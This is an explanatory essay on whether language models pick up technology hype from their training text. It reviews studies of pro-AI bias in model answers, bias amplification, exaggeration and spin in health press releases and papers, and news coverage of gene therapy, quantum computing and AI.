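# Whether language models inherit technology hype from their training text

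## What counts as technology hype, and what would it mean for a model to inherit it?

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text, much of it from the web. Much of the web's text about new technologies comes from companies, investors, university press offices and others with a reason to promote them. A model that learns from such text might repeat its exaggerations, add to them or correct for them. Researchers have studied this mostly in the case of artificial intelligence (AI) itself.

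An AI assistant asked "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" will very likely put AI first, though the question never mentions it. Answers about the top investment sectors often include AI too. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, put a hundred questions of this kind to eleven models and found AI in about three-quarters of the answers, usually in first place.

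AI may deserve its place on the model's list, so its appearance there is not necessarily hype. Nobody publishes a correct list of five fields, so we can't measure how far the model's list overstates AI. For that reason, Trabelsi and colleagues call the result "prominence" and reserve "bias" for tasks with a recorded answer, such as what a job pays. The wording of the questions also encourages newer answers, because all hundred ask for the top, best or most promising options at present. A student who asked what to study for a forty-year career might get a different list.

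### What the word covers

Technology hype means claiming more about a technology's benefits, speed or importance than the evidence supports. This definition follows the philosopher Intemann (2022), who describes hype in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* as inappropriately optimistic exaggeration. Intemann calls the opposite error, overstating risks and doubts, alarmism.

Other writers define hype differently. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, uses the word for how much people want a thing, talk about it and find it exciting. It treats this as separate from the thing's real value, so a heavily hyped technology can deserve the excitement. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a process in which expectations and attention rise, often followed by disappointment and occasionally by a breakthrough. Both usages concern excitement and don't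 settle whether a given sentence overstates the facts, which we need to know before concluding that a model has inherited hype. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper on the language of AI, remarks that whoever takes part in hype helps to create it. This applies to models too, because an assistant that repeats inflated claims to its users would be a new source of them.

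Writers can inflate the attention they give a technology, their tone, the strength of their factual claims, and the probabilities they give to future events. Attention is how often they name the technology, regardless of what they say about it. They inflate tone with words like "revolutionary" and "promising". They inflate a factual claim when they turn "may help some patients" into "helps patients", and a probability when they give a 70% chance that most hospitals will use some tool by 2030 but the evidence supports 40%. Readers can check a factual claim against the study behind it, and a set of probabilities against what later happened, but they usually have no such check for attention and tone.

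The four do not always occur together, and this has misled researchers. Many studies of hype count how often news articles mention benefits and how often they mention risks. Intemann objects that articles may mention benefits more often because the benefits really are larger or more likely. Counting can also miss hype. In one study of North American coverage of the gene-editing technique CRISPR, 61% of the articles discussed risks and concerns, which the researchers took as a fairly healthy sign. But 83% of the articles dealt with medicine and only about a quarter with animals or plants, where working applications were closer. Readers of even-handed articles could therefore get the wrong idea of when applications would arrive. Articles can also mislead by omission. Most stories about athletes who had platelet-rich plasma injections did not claim that scientific evidence supported the treatment,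 but they also left out that the evidence mostly did not support it.

### Two ways to judge a claim

A claim is inflated under the evidence standard if it went beyond what people knew when they made it, and under the outcome standard if it went beyond what later happened. The two standards often lead to the same conclusion, but a claim can be inflated under one and not the other.

Intemann discusses a June 2016 *Washington Post* headline that credited a stem-cell experiment with helping a stroke patient to walk. The trial was designed to test safety in eighteen patients, with no comparison group, so it could not show that the cells caused anyone's recovery. If a large randomised trial later showed that the therapy works, the headline would have been right all along by the outcome standard, but it would still be hype by the evidence standard, because the evidence available in 2016 did not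 support it.

The opposite disagreement is also possible. A forecaster who gives a drug a 70% chance of approval after strong early trials has made a reasonable claim, even if the regulator later turns the drug down. A single failure is very weak evidence against a 70% forecast. The outcome standard is useful only over many forecasts. If events that someone rated at 70% happen 40% of the time, the ratings were too high.

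The evidence standard has a weakness too, because two careful people can disagree about how much evidence a claim needs. Intemann argues that the amount depends on the consequences of being wrong. Political leaders promoted hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on two studies with fewer than forty patients each, neither of them a randomised controlled trial. The drug had known side effects, and lupus patients who needed it faced shortages. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that BPA, an ingredient in plastic, damaged the eggs of mice, and she later warned the public on evidence that was also thin. Because the chemical might have harmed infants drinking from plastic bottles, Intemann thinks it may have been right to require less evidence in that case.

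### Where inflated text can enter

An assistant is trained in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular habit of answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the open model family of the same name, divides post-training into three parts. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, preference tuning makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less so, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well.

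The training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage, and 45 billion in post-training, so post-training made up less than 1% of the total. Commercial models follow the same outline. Anthropic's September 2026 description of Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, followed by "substantial post-training".

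A promotional slant can enter a model's answers at three points. The first is pretraining, where the text includes press releases and product pages. The second is post-training, where the example answers may be enthusiastic, or the people and models that compare answers may rate upbeat answers higher, even if no press release is involved. The third is retrieval, which happens after training, when many assistants fetch documents to read before answering a user's question. A model with no slant of its own can still give an inflated answer if the search returns a vendor's brochure. Trabelsi and colleagues sent their questions with no additional context, so their results concern the effects of training, not retrieval.

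Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the cutoff of Claude Fable 5 at January 2026. Asked the following December about the best fields "right now", and without retrieval, that model answers from text that is at best most of a year old. If the text stops while expectations for a technology are still rising, it contains the promises but none of the follow-up. Under the evidence standard, it would be unfair to blame a model for missing a failure that came after its cutoff. Under the outcome standard, a forecast is a real test only if the event falls after the cutoff, because otherwise the training text may contain the answer.

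### What a claim of inheritance needs

Inheritance means that a slant in a model's output is caused by the same slant in its training text. Anyone who asserts it has three things to show:

1. The training text is inflated.
2. The model's output is inflated, measured against some benchmark.
3. The inflation in the text causes the inflation in the output.

Examples of exaggerated press releases do not establish the first point, because the same collection also holds textbooks, sceptical essays and reports of failed trials. The proportions matter, and outsiders cannot examine them for most commercial models. In its public summary of the training content of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) gives the dates of its web crawling (March 2024 to July 2026) and says that the crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. These details do not show how much of the text comes from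 press releases.

The second point needs a measure that keeps direction. Signed error is the estimate minus the true value, with its plus or minus sign left on. For salaries, Trabelsi and colleagues use a percentage version:

signed percentage error = (estimated salary − actual salary) ÷ actual salary × 100

If a model estimates the salary of a $100,000 AI job at $110,000, its error is +10%. That error alone does not show a preference for AI, because the model may overestimate every salary. Each AI job is therefore compared with a non-AI job in the same occupation, state and industry. If the model overestimates the matched job's salary by 4%, the pro-AI bias is the difference between the two errors, or six percentage points.

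Most common accuracy measures ignore whether a forecast was too high or too low. As an invented example, suppose two forecasters estimate what share of firms in four industries will use some new tool.

| Industry | True share | Forecaster A | A's signed error | Forecaster B | B's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 20% | 25% | +5 | 25% | +5 |
| Banking | 40% | 55% | +15 | 55% | +15 |
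| Farming | 30% | 38% | +8 | 22% | −8 |
| Publishing | 50% | 62% | +12 | 38% | −12 |
| Average signed error | | | +10 | | 0 |
| Average absolute error | | | 10 | | 10 |

A and B have the same absolute error. But A is too high every time, so an investor who relied on it would overpay in all four industries, while B's errors cancel out. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts, also drops the sign of each error, because it averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0).

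Signed error requires a true value, and many questions about the future do not have one yet. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) try to avoid needing one by asking a model for the chance that a venture succeeds and, separately, the chance that it fails. The two answers should add up to 100, and they count anything above that as optimism and anything below as pessimism. But the sum treats success and failure alike, so a model scores +10 whether it answers 70 for success and 40 for failure or the reverse. A model that overestimates every chance of success by ten points and underestimates every chance of failure by ten points scores zero, although it is plainly optimistic. The score can therefore detect incoherent probabilities, but it is weak evidence about hype.

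The third point, the cause, is the hardest. A model might favour AI because its training text exaggerates, because the field really is growing and the text reports this accurately, or because of something that happened in post-training. Resnik (2024) gives some theoretical reason to expect inheritance, arguing in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that bias follows directly from the way these models are designed. This still needs to be tested, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of reasoning biases, offers a workable design. It takes two base models with different pretraining and trains each on two sets of instruction data. A slant that stays with the base model whichever set is used probably comes from pretraining, while one that changes with the instruction data probably comes from post-training.

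### Amplification and slants from post-training

A model can also amplify a slant, making it stronger in the output than in the training data. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) discusses an image-labelling model whose training data paired keyboards with men 70% of the time. The model's own labels paired them 83% of the time, so it had amplified the association by 13 points. A negative difference would mean that the model had dampened the association. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out that a difference of zero does not mean the model is unbiased, only that it added nothing to the bias in the data.

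Amplification can come from the rule that turns a model's scores into answers, rather than from anything the model learned. Wang and Russakovsky found that the same image model predicted "man" more often than men appeared. When they moved the cut-off score for that label until the proportions matched, average amplification across all the objects fell from 0.040 to 0.001, so nearly all of it had come from the cut-off. Something similar can happen with text. Suppose 40% of articles about what to study put AI first and no other field gets above 15%. A model that reproduces those proportions exactly, but always gives its most likely answer, will put AI first every time. AI could therefore top the list in every test even if the training text were only moderately enthusiastic about it.

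Finally, a slant may be absent from the base model and appear only after further training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 to make thousands of arbitrary choices and counted how often it gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 tries. The base model did so for 18% of the requests, the version after supervised fine-tuning for 36% and the finished model for 52%. When asked to pick a popular butterfly, the fine-tuned version always named the monarch, and it still did so in 93% of reworded requests. Its most common random number was 42, but it gave that answer in only 13% of reworded requests. Of the habits that best survived rewording, 62% matched the base model's most common answer, compared with 21% of the most fragile ones. One assistant can apparently have both inherited and newly acquired habits.

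Post-training also shifts different models in different directions. In Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of base models with their finished versions, the combined score for success and failure rose in all four Llama pairs and fell in all five Qwen pairs. Whatever that score measures, pretraining alone did not determine it. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* that each successive stage of Olmo 3's post-training raised the odds that the model would make a character female, compared with the base model. Anyone who compared only the finished assistant with web text would have attributed the whole difference to one step. Separating the steps also requires the base model, which the companies behind the most widely used assistants generally do not release.

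## How much do press releases and science news exaggerate?

A model can only inherit exaggeration that its training text contains. The most careful measurements of exaggeration in such text come from health research, where most press releases and many news stories report on a published paper. Researchers can compare the paper, the press release and the news story to see where a claim became stronger.

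### Comparing papers, press releases and news stories

Most research on this question follows the approach of Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*. They collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers those releases described, and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers, claims of cause and effect drawn from correlations, and claims about people drawn from studies of animals, cells or computer simulations.

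To score a causal claim, a coder finds the strongest statement in the paper's abstract and discussion and places it on a seven-step scale. Saying that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer ranks fairly low, "might increase" the risk ranks higher, "can increase" higher still, and "increases" ranks highest. The coder then does the same for the title and first two sentences of the press release and each news story, because writers usually put their main claim there. A press release counts as exaggerated if it ranks higher than the paper. Advice has a four-step scale, from no advice to explicit advice to the public. Coding each set of documents took three to four hours. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the work and agreed with the first 91% of the time.

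By this measure, 40% of the press releases exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated a causal claim, and 36% exaggerated what a non-human study meant for people. The news stories mostly matched the press releases. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

Sumner and colleagues express this link as an odds ratio. A rate of 81% means odds of 81 to 19, or about 4.3, and a rate of 18% means odds of 18 to 82, or about 0.22. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 20, although exaggeration was only four and a half times as common in one group as in the other. The odds ratio for animal studies was higher, at 56, but it rests on 48 press releases that had news coverage, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 15 to 211.

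Two later studies used nearly the same coding. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covered 534 press releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) sampled 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015, issued by the same 20 universities as the earlier study.

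| Press releases | Kind of claim | Share of press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the press release did | News that exaggerated when the press release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Universities, 2011 | Causal | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Universities, 2011 | Non-human to human | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
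| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Journals, 2011 | Causal | 21% | 80% | 26% | 10.9 |
| Journals, 2011 | Non-human to human | 11% | too few cases | too few cases | – |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Causal | 27% | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Non-human to human | 21% | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

The link for advice was weaker in the journal sample and disappeared in the last one. Bratton and colleagues suspect this is because the coding method counts sensible warnings as exaggeration. For example, a journalist who reports a benefit of chocolate and adds a warning not to eat too much has given advice that the paper did not contain.

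Some of the 36% for animal studies was probably due to concealment rather than promotion. Researchers and press officers told Bratton and colleagues that they had sometimes left the animals out of a press release to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories. In 2014 most of the universities signed an agreement to mention animal research openly, and the share of exaggerated press releases was lower in the new sample.

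Causal claims give the steadiest results, but the rate of exaggeration still depends on how it is defined. Later research showed that readers do not consistently see "might cause" as stronger than "linked to". When the researchers stopped counting shifts between such phrases as exaggeration, the share for 2011 fell from 33% to 19%. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) used this narrower definition and found causal overstatement in 28% of press releases from the first half of 2014 and 13% from the first half of 2015. The first Sumner paper came out between those two periods and received a lot of attention. But the comparison covers only 98 press releases, and Bratton and colleagues accept that the drop may be a natural fluctuation.

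I would not put much weight on any single percentage here.

Between an eighth and a third of these press releases appear to have overstated a causal claim, depending on the year, the source and the definition.

### Do exaggerated press releases cause exaggerated news?

The association alone does not show that exaggeration in press releases causes exaggeration in the news. Some findings are tempting to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist might overstate the same study independently. Sumner and colleagues raise this possibility but think it unlikely to explain the whole association, because journalists are known to rely on press releases and often reuse their quotes.

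Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested the question by changing press releases before they went out. Nine British press offices sent them 312 drafts, and the researchers assigned each draft at random to one of four groups:

- In one group they reworded the headline and main claims to fit the evidence, with "may" or "might" for correlations and direct causal language for experiments.
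- In another they added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.
- A third group received both changes.
- The control group received a harmless substitution, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices were free to reject any suggestion. Coders who did not know the groups then examined 2,257 news items.

News headlines fitted the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had tried to reword the press release and in 52% when they had not, a small but statistically significant difference. The figures were 62% and 60% for the main claims in the stories, and 15% and 10% for statements about causality, but chance could explain both gaps. The headline rate also varied between the reworded groups, from 62% with both changes to 49% with rewording alone, slightly below the control group's 52%.

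Adams and colleagues also compared news items by what the final press release said, regardless of its assigned group, and found much larger differences. The main claim in the news fitted the evidence 67% of the time when the press release's main claim did, and 39% of the time when it did not. Statements about causality appeared in 20% of news items when the press release had one and in under 1% otherwise. But this comparison is not randomised, so it has the same weakness as the earlier studies.

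The randomised differences were small partly because the press offices had already become more careful. In the final press releases, 91% of main claims fitted the evidence in the groups with rewording and 82% in the others, a gap of only nine points. If the wording of the press release caused the whole 28-point difference in the news (67% against 39%), a nine-point change in press releases would move the news by about two and a half points. The trial found a difference of two points. For statements about causality, the same calculation gives between four and five points, and the trial found five. The results are therefore about what a fully causal link would produce, but the trial was not sensitive enough to distinguish such a link from no link.

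### Spin in the papers themselves

All of these studies use the paper as the baseline, so they don't measure exaggeration in the paper itself. In the 2020 study, Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of 168 papers with purely correlational evidence made causal claims.

Medical researchers call reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than the data show "spin". In an influential 2010 paper, *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials whose main result was not statistically significant, meaning the trial had not shown the treatment to work better than the alternative. They found spin in 18% of the titles and 58% of the abstracts' conclusions. Almost a quarter of the conclusions discussed only the treatment's effectiveness.

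Later counts in other fields are similar. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* reports spin in 57% of the abstracts from 93 heart trials in leading journals, and Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology Randomized Controlled*, found it in 35 of 66 abstracts. These samples contain only trials with disappointing main results, where the temptation to spin results is greatest, so the rates may not hold for medical papers in general. For studies without random assignment, *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* reports some form of spin in 84% of 128 abstracts, most often causal language, and promotional wording in about a quarter.

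Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, traced spin through the abstract, press release and news coverage of 41 trials. Seventeen of the abstracts had spin in their conclusions, and in 16 of those cases the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news. Of the 24 trials whose abstracts had no spin, only three had a press release that added some. In the full sample of 70 trials, assessors judged the treatment beneficial in 54% of cases when they read the papers and 79% when they read the press releases. However, identifying spin takes judgement, and the two coders agreed only moderately.

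This shifts much of the responsibility from press offices back to scientists. It also matters for language models because abstracts are usually free to read, while many full papers are behind paywalls. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open model from OpenAI rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result, on a scale from 1 to 10. In six of the journals, the result was stated most weakly in the discussion section and more strongly in the abstract. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference. A model that had seen only the abstracts might therefore learn to be too confident. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, reasoning that how a model reads the text is what matters here. The ratings also don't show which section fits the evidence better, since a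 discussion can understate a result.

Scientists may also be writing more boldly. Thelwall cites a study by Yao and colleagues, who counted hedging words such as "might" in 2,652 articles from the journal *Science* and found that they became rarer between 1997 and 2021.

The nearest equivalent for research on AI itself is *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and had eight language models compare each claim with the evidence in the rest of the paper. Scores range from 0 (fully supported by the evidence) to 1 (clearly overstated). They rose by 0.028 on average when the models also read the paper's peer reviews. Two human evaluators checked 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect.

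James and colleagues built this collection to train an automatic detector and included only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score, so it is not a survey of how often AI researchers exaggerate. Using language models as judges is also risky here, because models that had learned a field's habit of overstatement might fail to detect it.

### How readers respond to spin

Experiments show that spin can change what people believe. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, gave 900 patients and carers a news story about a drug, either as published or rewritten without spin. Readers rated the chance that the drug would help patients from 0 to 10. Those who read the original version gave higher ratings, by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early human trials and 2.3 for later randomised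 trials. The researchers had picked stories with a lot of spin and added warnings to the rewritten versions, so the effect of ordinary spin alone is probably smaller.

Expertise protects readers somewhat against spin. In an earlier trial with 300 clinicians with research experience, spin in the abstracts of cancer trials raised the ratings by only 0.7 points on the same kind of scale. The clinicians also thought the spun trials were less rigorous, but were more interested in reading the full papers.

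*Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation* (Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke, 2022) tested 297 readers, mostly French health students, using abstracts of an invented trial of two painkillers. The difference between the drugs was the same in every version, but the abstracts varied in spin and in whether the result just reached or just missed statistical significance. Readers rated their agreement that one drug was better from 1 to 7. When the result missed significance, the median rating was 1 without spin and 6 with it. When the result reached significance, the median was 7 with or without spin.

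Readers can resist an overstated conclusion if they have the main result in front of them. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (2019), Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which Japanese primary-care doctors had judged abstracts soundly despite overstated conclusions. The trial's organisers had added the main result to any abstract that lacked it. Doctors who had led clinical research had nearly three times the odds of marking down an overstated conclusion, but they also judged sound conclusions more harshly. Researchers have begun to test whether language models respond to spun abstracts as people do.

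### Accurate coverage and caveats

Much science writing does not exaggerate in these ways. In all three samples of press releases, most causal claims were no stronger than those in the paper. Boutron and colleagues also cite a study that compared newspaper stories on genetics with the papers they covered and found that the stories reported the results accurately. But both the papers and the stories stressed benefits too much and risks too little, so even an accurate story can pass on a paper's slant.

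Press releases don't seem to need exaggeration to get into the news. In the 2014 study, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims received coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the journal sample, 34% of press releases with exaggerated advice received coverage, compared with 53% of the others. The Adams trial found coverage of 55% whether or not the researchers had tried to align the claims with the evidence. However, a Dutch study of 129 press releases, which Bratton and colleagues describe, found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to be picked up.

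Caveats do not appear to deter journalists either. Sumner and colleagues combined their university and journal samples and found that 63% of press releases with a caveat about a causal claim got news coverage, compared with 47% of those without one. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Press offices may add caveats mainly when they already expect interest, so these numbers do not prove that caveats are harmless. When a press release had a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of the resulting news stories had one too, compared with 10% otherwise. Caveats were rare in the news mainly because only about one in seven press releases included them.

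### Health research, with papers as the yardstick

Comparing a press release with its paper is a rough version of the evidence standard, because it assumes the paper is sound. It does not test the outcome standard. Bratton and colleagues cite research that later meta-analyses, which pool many studies, fail to confirm about half of the correlations behind causal claims in the media. The Sumner studies would count a journalist who repeated one of those findings word for word as accurate, even though later meta-analyses did not confirm it.

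The rates may not apply to technology either. These studies concern health, and their press releases come from universities and journals, whose staff usually have a peer-reviewed paper to work from and scientists who can object. The studies also measure how strongly writers state an existing finding, while much technology hype consists of predictions about how soon a product will arrive and how large its effects will be. Companies often announce such products without a published study, so researchers checking the announcement for exaggeration have nothing to compare it with.

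## Was coverage of emerging technologies, including AI, inflated?

Researchers can check a press release against the study it describes, but there is no such study to check for an article about what quantum computers will do in 2040. Most research on technology news therefore relies on content analysis, in which coders read a sample of articles and record, by fixed rules, what each contains, such as a benefit, a risk, a date or a quoted expert. This shows what newspapers emphasise and leave out, but it shows exaggeration only if the coders also have something to compare the articles with.

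### Genetics and gene therapy

In genetics, coders could check for exaggeration by comparing news stories with the published papers that most of them report on. In 2004 Tania Bubela and Timothy Caulfield compared 627 newspaper articles from Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia with the 111 papers behind them. According to Progress Educational Trust's *No evidence of media genohype*, they found no exaggerated claims in 63% of the articles, slight exaggeration in 26%, and moderate to high exaggeration in 11%. Caulfield called this result surprising. However, 85% of the articles discussed only benefits.

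*Ocular gene transfer in the spotlight* (Benjaminy and Bubela, 2014) examined 158 articles about gene therapy for inherited blindness, published from 1990 to 2012 in leading American, Canadian and British newspapers. Coders recorded each article's main theme, its sources, and every benefit and risk it named. They counted an article as positive if it named more benefits than risks. If the numbers were equal, they compared the size of the benefits and risks, so a "cure for blindness" outweighed the expense of a trial.

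The median article on retinal gene therapy named three benefits and no risks. Celebration of progress was the main theme in 61% of the articles, and only 43% mentioned any risk, although the risks included losing an eye. Intemann's objection to this kind of counting implies that the imbalance alone does not prove hype. The articles' promises are stronger evidence. They ranged from slower vision loss to a complete cure, and a cure came up most often. Gene therapy can restore dormant cells in the retina but cannot revive dead ones, so it could not provide a cure even in theory.

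Most of the quoted experts were researchers from universities, institutes or government. They appeared in 85% of the Canadian articles, 57% of the British and 38% of the American. Only one article included an interview with a company scientist, and one other gave a biotechnology firm's views. But academic sources have their own interests, because they need funding and patients for their trials. Just 39% of the articles said who had paid for the research.

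Other work on medical genetics found a similar pattern. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) cites an analysis of 774 articles on personalised medicine, about 82% of which were positive, stressing benefits and playing down concerns. *Scientific clickbait* (Morosoli, Colodro-Conde and colleagues, 2024) examined online coverage of 3,555 papers that searched whole genomes for links to diseases and other traits. The coverage rarely mentioned ethical issues, while mentions of practical use became more common between 2005 and 2018. Only 22.9% of the papers received any coverage, so readers also saw only a selection of the research.

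### Quantum technology

Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations that would take ordinary computers far too long. Most useful applications don't exist yet, so journalists have to write about expectations. Wang and Xu (2025), in *This Emerging Technology is Revolutionary!*, studied 192 online stories about quantum science from leading American outlets in 2022 and 2023. They built on existing lists of hype words to identify exaggeration, and coded separately for benefits, risks and uncertainty.

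About 16% of the stories exaggerated. More than three-quarters mentioned no risks, and almost 70% did not mention that the science was uncertain. Coverage of genetics twenty years earlier was similar. It was normally one-sided, but outright overstatement was fairly uncommon. However, a list of hype words measures tone, so it would miss a calmly worded prediction that gave a date twenty years too early.

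Meinsma, Rothe and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum in the media*, found a similar imbalance in 385 articles on quantum science and technology that six Dutch newspapers published between 2009 and 2021. The articles mentioned benefits regularly and risks less often. Journalists presented the subject as spooky or enigmatic in 24% of the articles, and wrote of economic growth or a race between competitors in 9%. Meinsma and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies and report that coverage of nanotechnology, stem cells and AI was positive overall. But Spanish newspapers reported controversies over nanotechnology early on, and American newspapers covered the risks of AI less often than its benefits but in more depth.

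Without a paper to compare with, a reader can still ask what experts know about a claim. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023) sorts statements about quantum computing into three levels:

- A fairly harmless one is that a known quantum method for factoring large numbers will break RSA, a widely used form of encryption.
- "Quantum computing will revolutionize drug development" is speculative.
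- The claim that quantum computers will let us solve NP-hard problems, a family of extremely difficult computing tasks, is scientifically absurd.

This applies the evidence standard to a technology that hardly exists yet. None of the newspaper studies above sorted its articles this way, so they don't show how much quantum coverage was absurd and how much was merely hopeful.

### Promises, money and the hype cycle

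Sociologists who study expectations treat promises as part of how a technology gets built. A promise attracts funders, political support and other researchers, which may help bring about what was promised. Wang and Xu describe how NASA used hyped language to win attention and money for exploring Mars, and how this pushed aside alternative ways of exploring the planet. When one group promises a great deal, its rivals feel pressure to match it. Scientists, press offices, journalists and investors can all gain from the same inflated claim, at least until the results fall short and the public loses trust.

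This makes the outcome standard harder to apply. If a founder promises a product on thin evidence, raises a billion dollars because of the promise and then delivers, the promise was hype when the founder made it, but it also helped bring about the product.

The best-known description of how expectations for a technology develop is the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner publishes for many technologies. On this curve, expectations climb steeply after an early breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations", collapse when products disappoint, and recover slowly to a plateau of ordinary use. Wang and Xu report that in 2021 Gartner placed quantum technology at the peak, at least a decade from the plateau.

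News coverage fits Gartner's curve only loosely. Meinsma and colleagues note that coverage of a new technology usually seems to rise and then fall, but in their sample, Dutch coverage of quantum science came in spikes, and the busiest years were 2014 and 2018, well before Gartner's peak. Gene therapy had a first wave of hype around 2000. *Promises Past and Future*, which examined British and American newspapers from January 2020 to April 2023, found a second wave of interest as treatments emerged. The curve would instead suggest a slow adjustment to reality at that stage.

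These tests are weak because article counts measure attention, while the curve describes expectations. The curve also has no fixed timescale, which makes it hard to disprove. A defender can call a second wave of interest a new cycle and a long silence a trough. A proper test would start with a list of technologies and follow all of them, including those that later vanished, because a curve fitted only to survivors will always end in a plateau. For now, Gartner's label for a technology is best treated as the firm's opinion about current expectations, and it is poor evidence that a crash is coming.

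### AI in the news

Before chatbots became popular, companies largely set the agenda for AI news. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles centred on companies' products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that a third of distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. According to Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists often presented AI as a good solution to public problems and rarely asked whether something else would work better.

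Gene therapy reporters had mostly gone to academics, whereas AI reporters went to people with products to sell. That is a good reason to suspect inflation, but like the earlier studies, this one did not check the companies' claims against evidence, so it did not measure any.

Studies of tone disagree. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes one analysis that found no negative slant in *New York Times* coverage from 1956 to 2018, and another that found the tone grew gradually more negative during the 2010s in a mix of specialist and established media. Its own results show that after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the amount of AI news grew enormously and language about danger and risk took up a larger share of it. Tone also varies by country. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found national pride,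 optimism and almost no mention of risk.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It covers 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote a one-sentence moral for each article, reduced it to two or three keywords, and rated the article as positive, neutral or negative. Piper and Pearman ran the same analysis on 4,000 articles from these outlets whose main subject was not AI.

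North American stories about AI favored words like "skepticism", "risk" and "greed" over "progress" and "collaboration". About 33% of them were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other three regions. North American articles on other subjects were also more negative, at 41% compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere, so the gap does not show a particular North American worry about AI. In all four regions, stories about AI were less often negative than stories about other subjects.

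Piper and Pearman then compared how often the morals were cautionary. North America was 15 percentage points ahead of the other regions, but only 5 points ahead once they allowed for the general tone of each article. Most of the gap is therefore associated with gloomier news in general. The method calls for some caution because the two models overlapped only modestly in the keywords they ranked highest, although human readers judged most of the keywords at least moderately relevant (96% for GPT-4o and 82% for Gemini). The sample also ends in September 2024, so it doesn't cover the past two years of news, and English-language outlets in China may differ from what most Chinese people read.

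### Inflated danger

A negative story is alarmist only if the danger it describes goes beyond the evidence, and none of these studies checked that. The growth in danger language after 2022 could reflect panic or a reasonable response to more capable systems.

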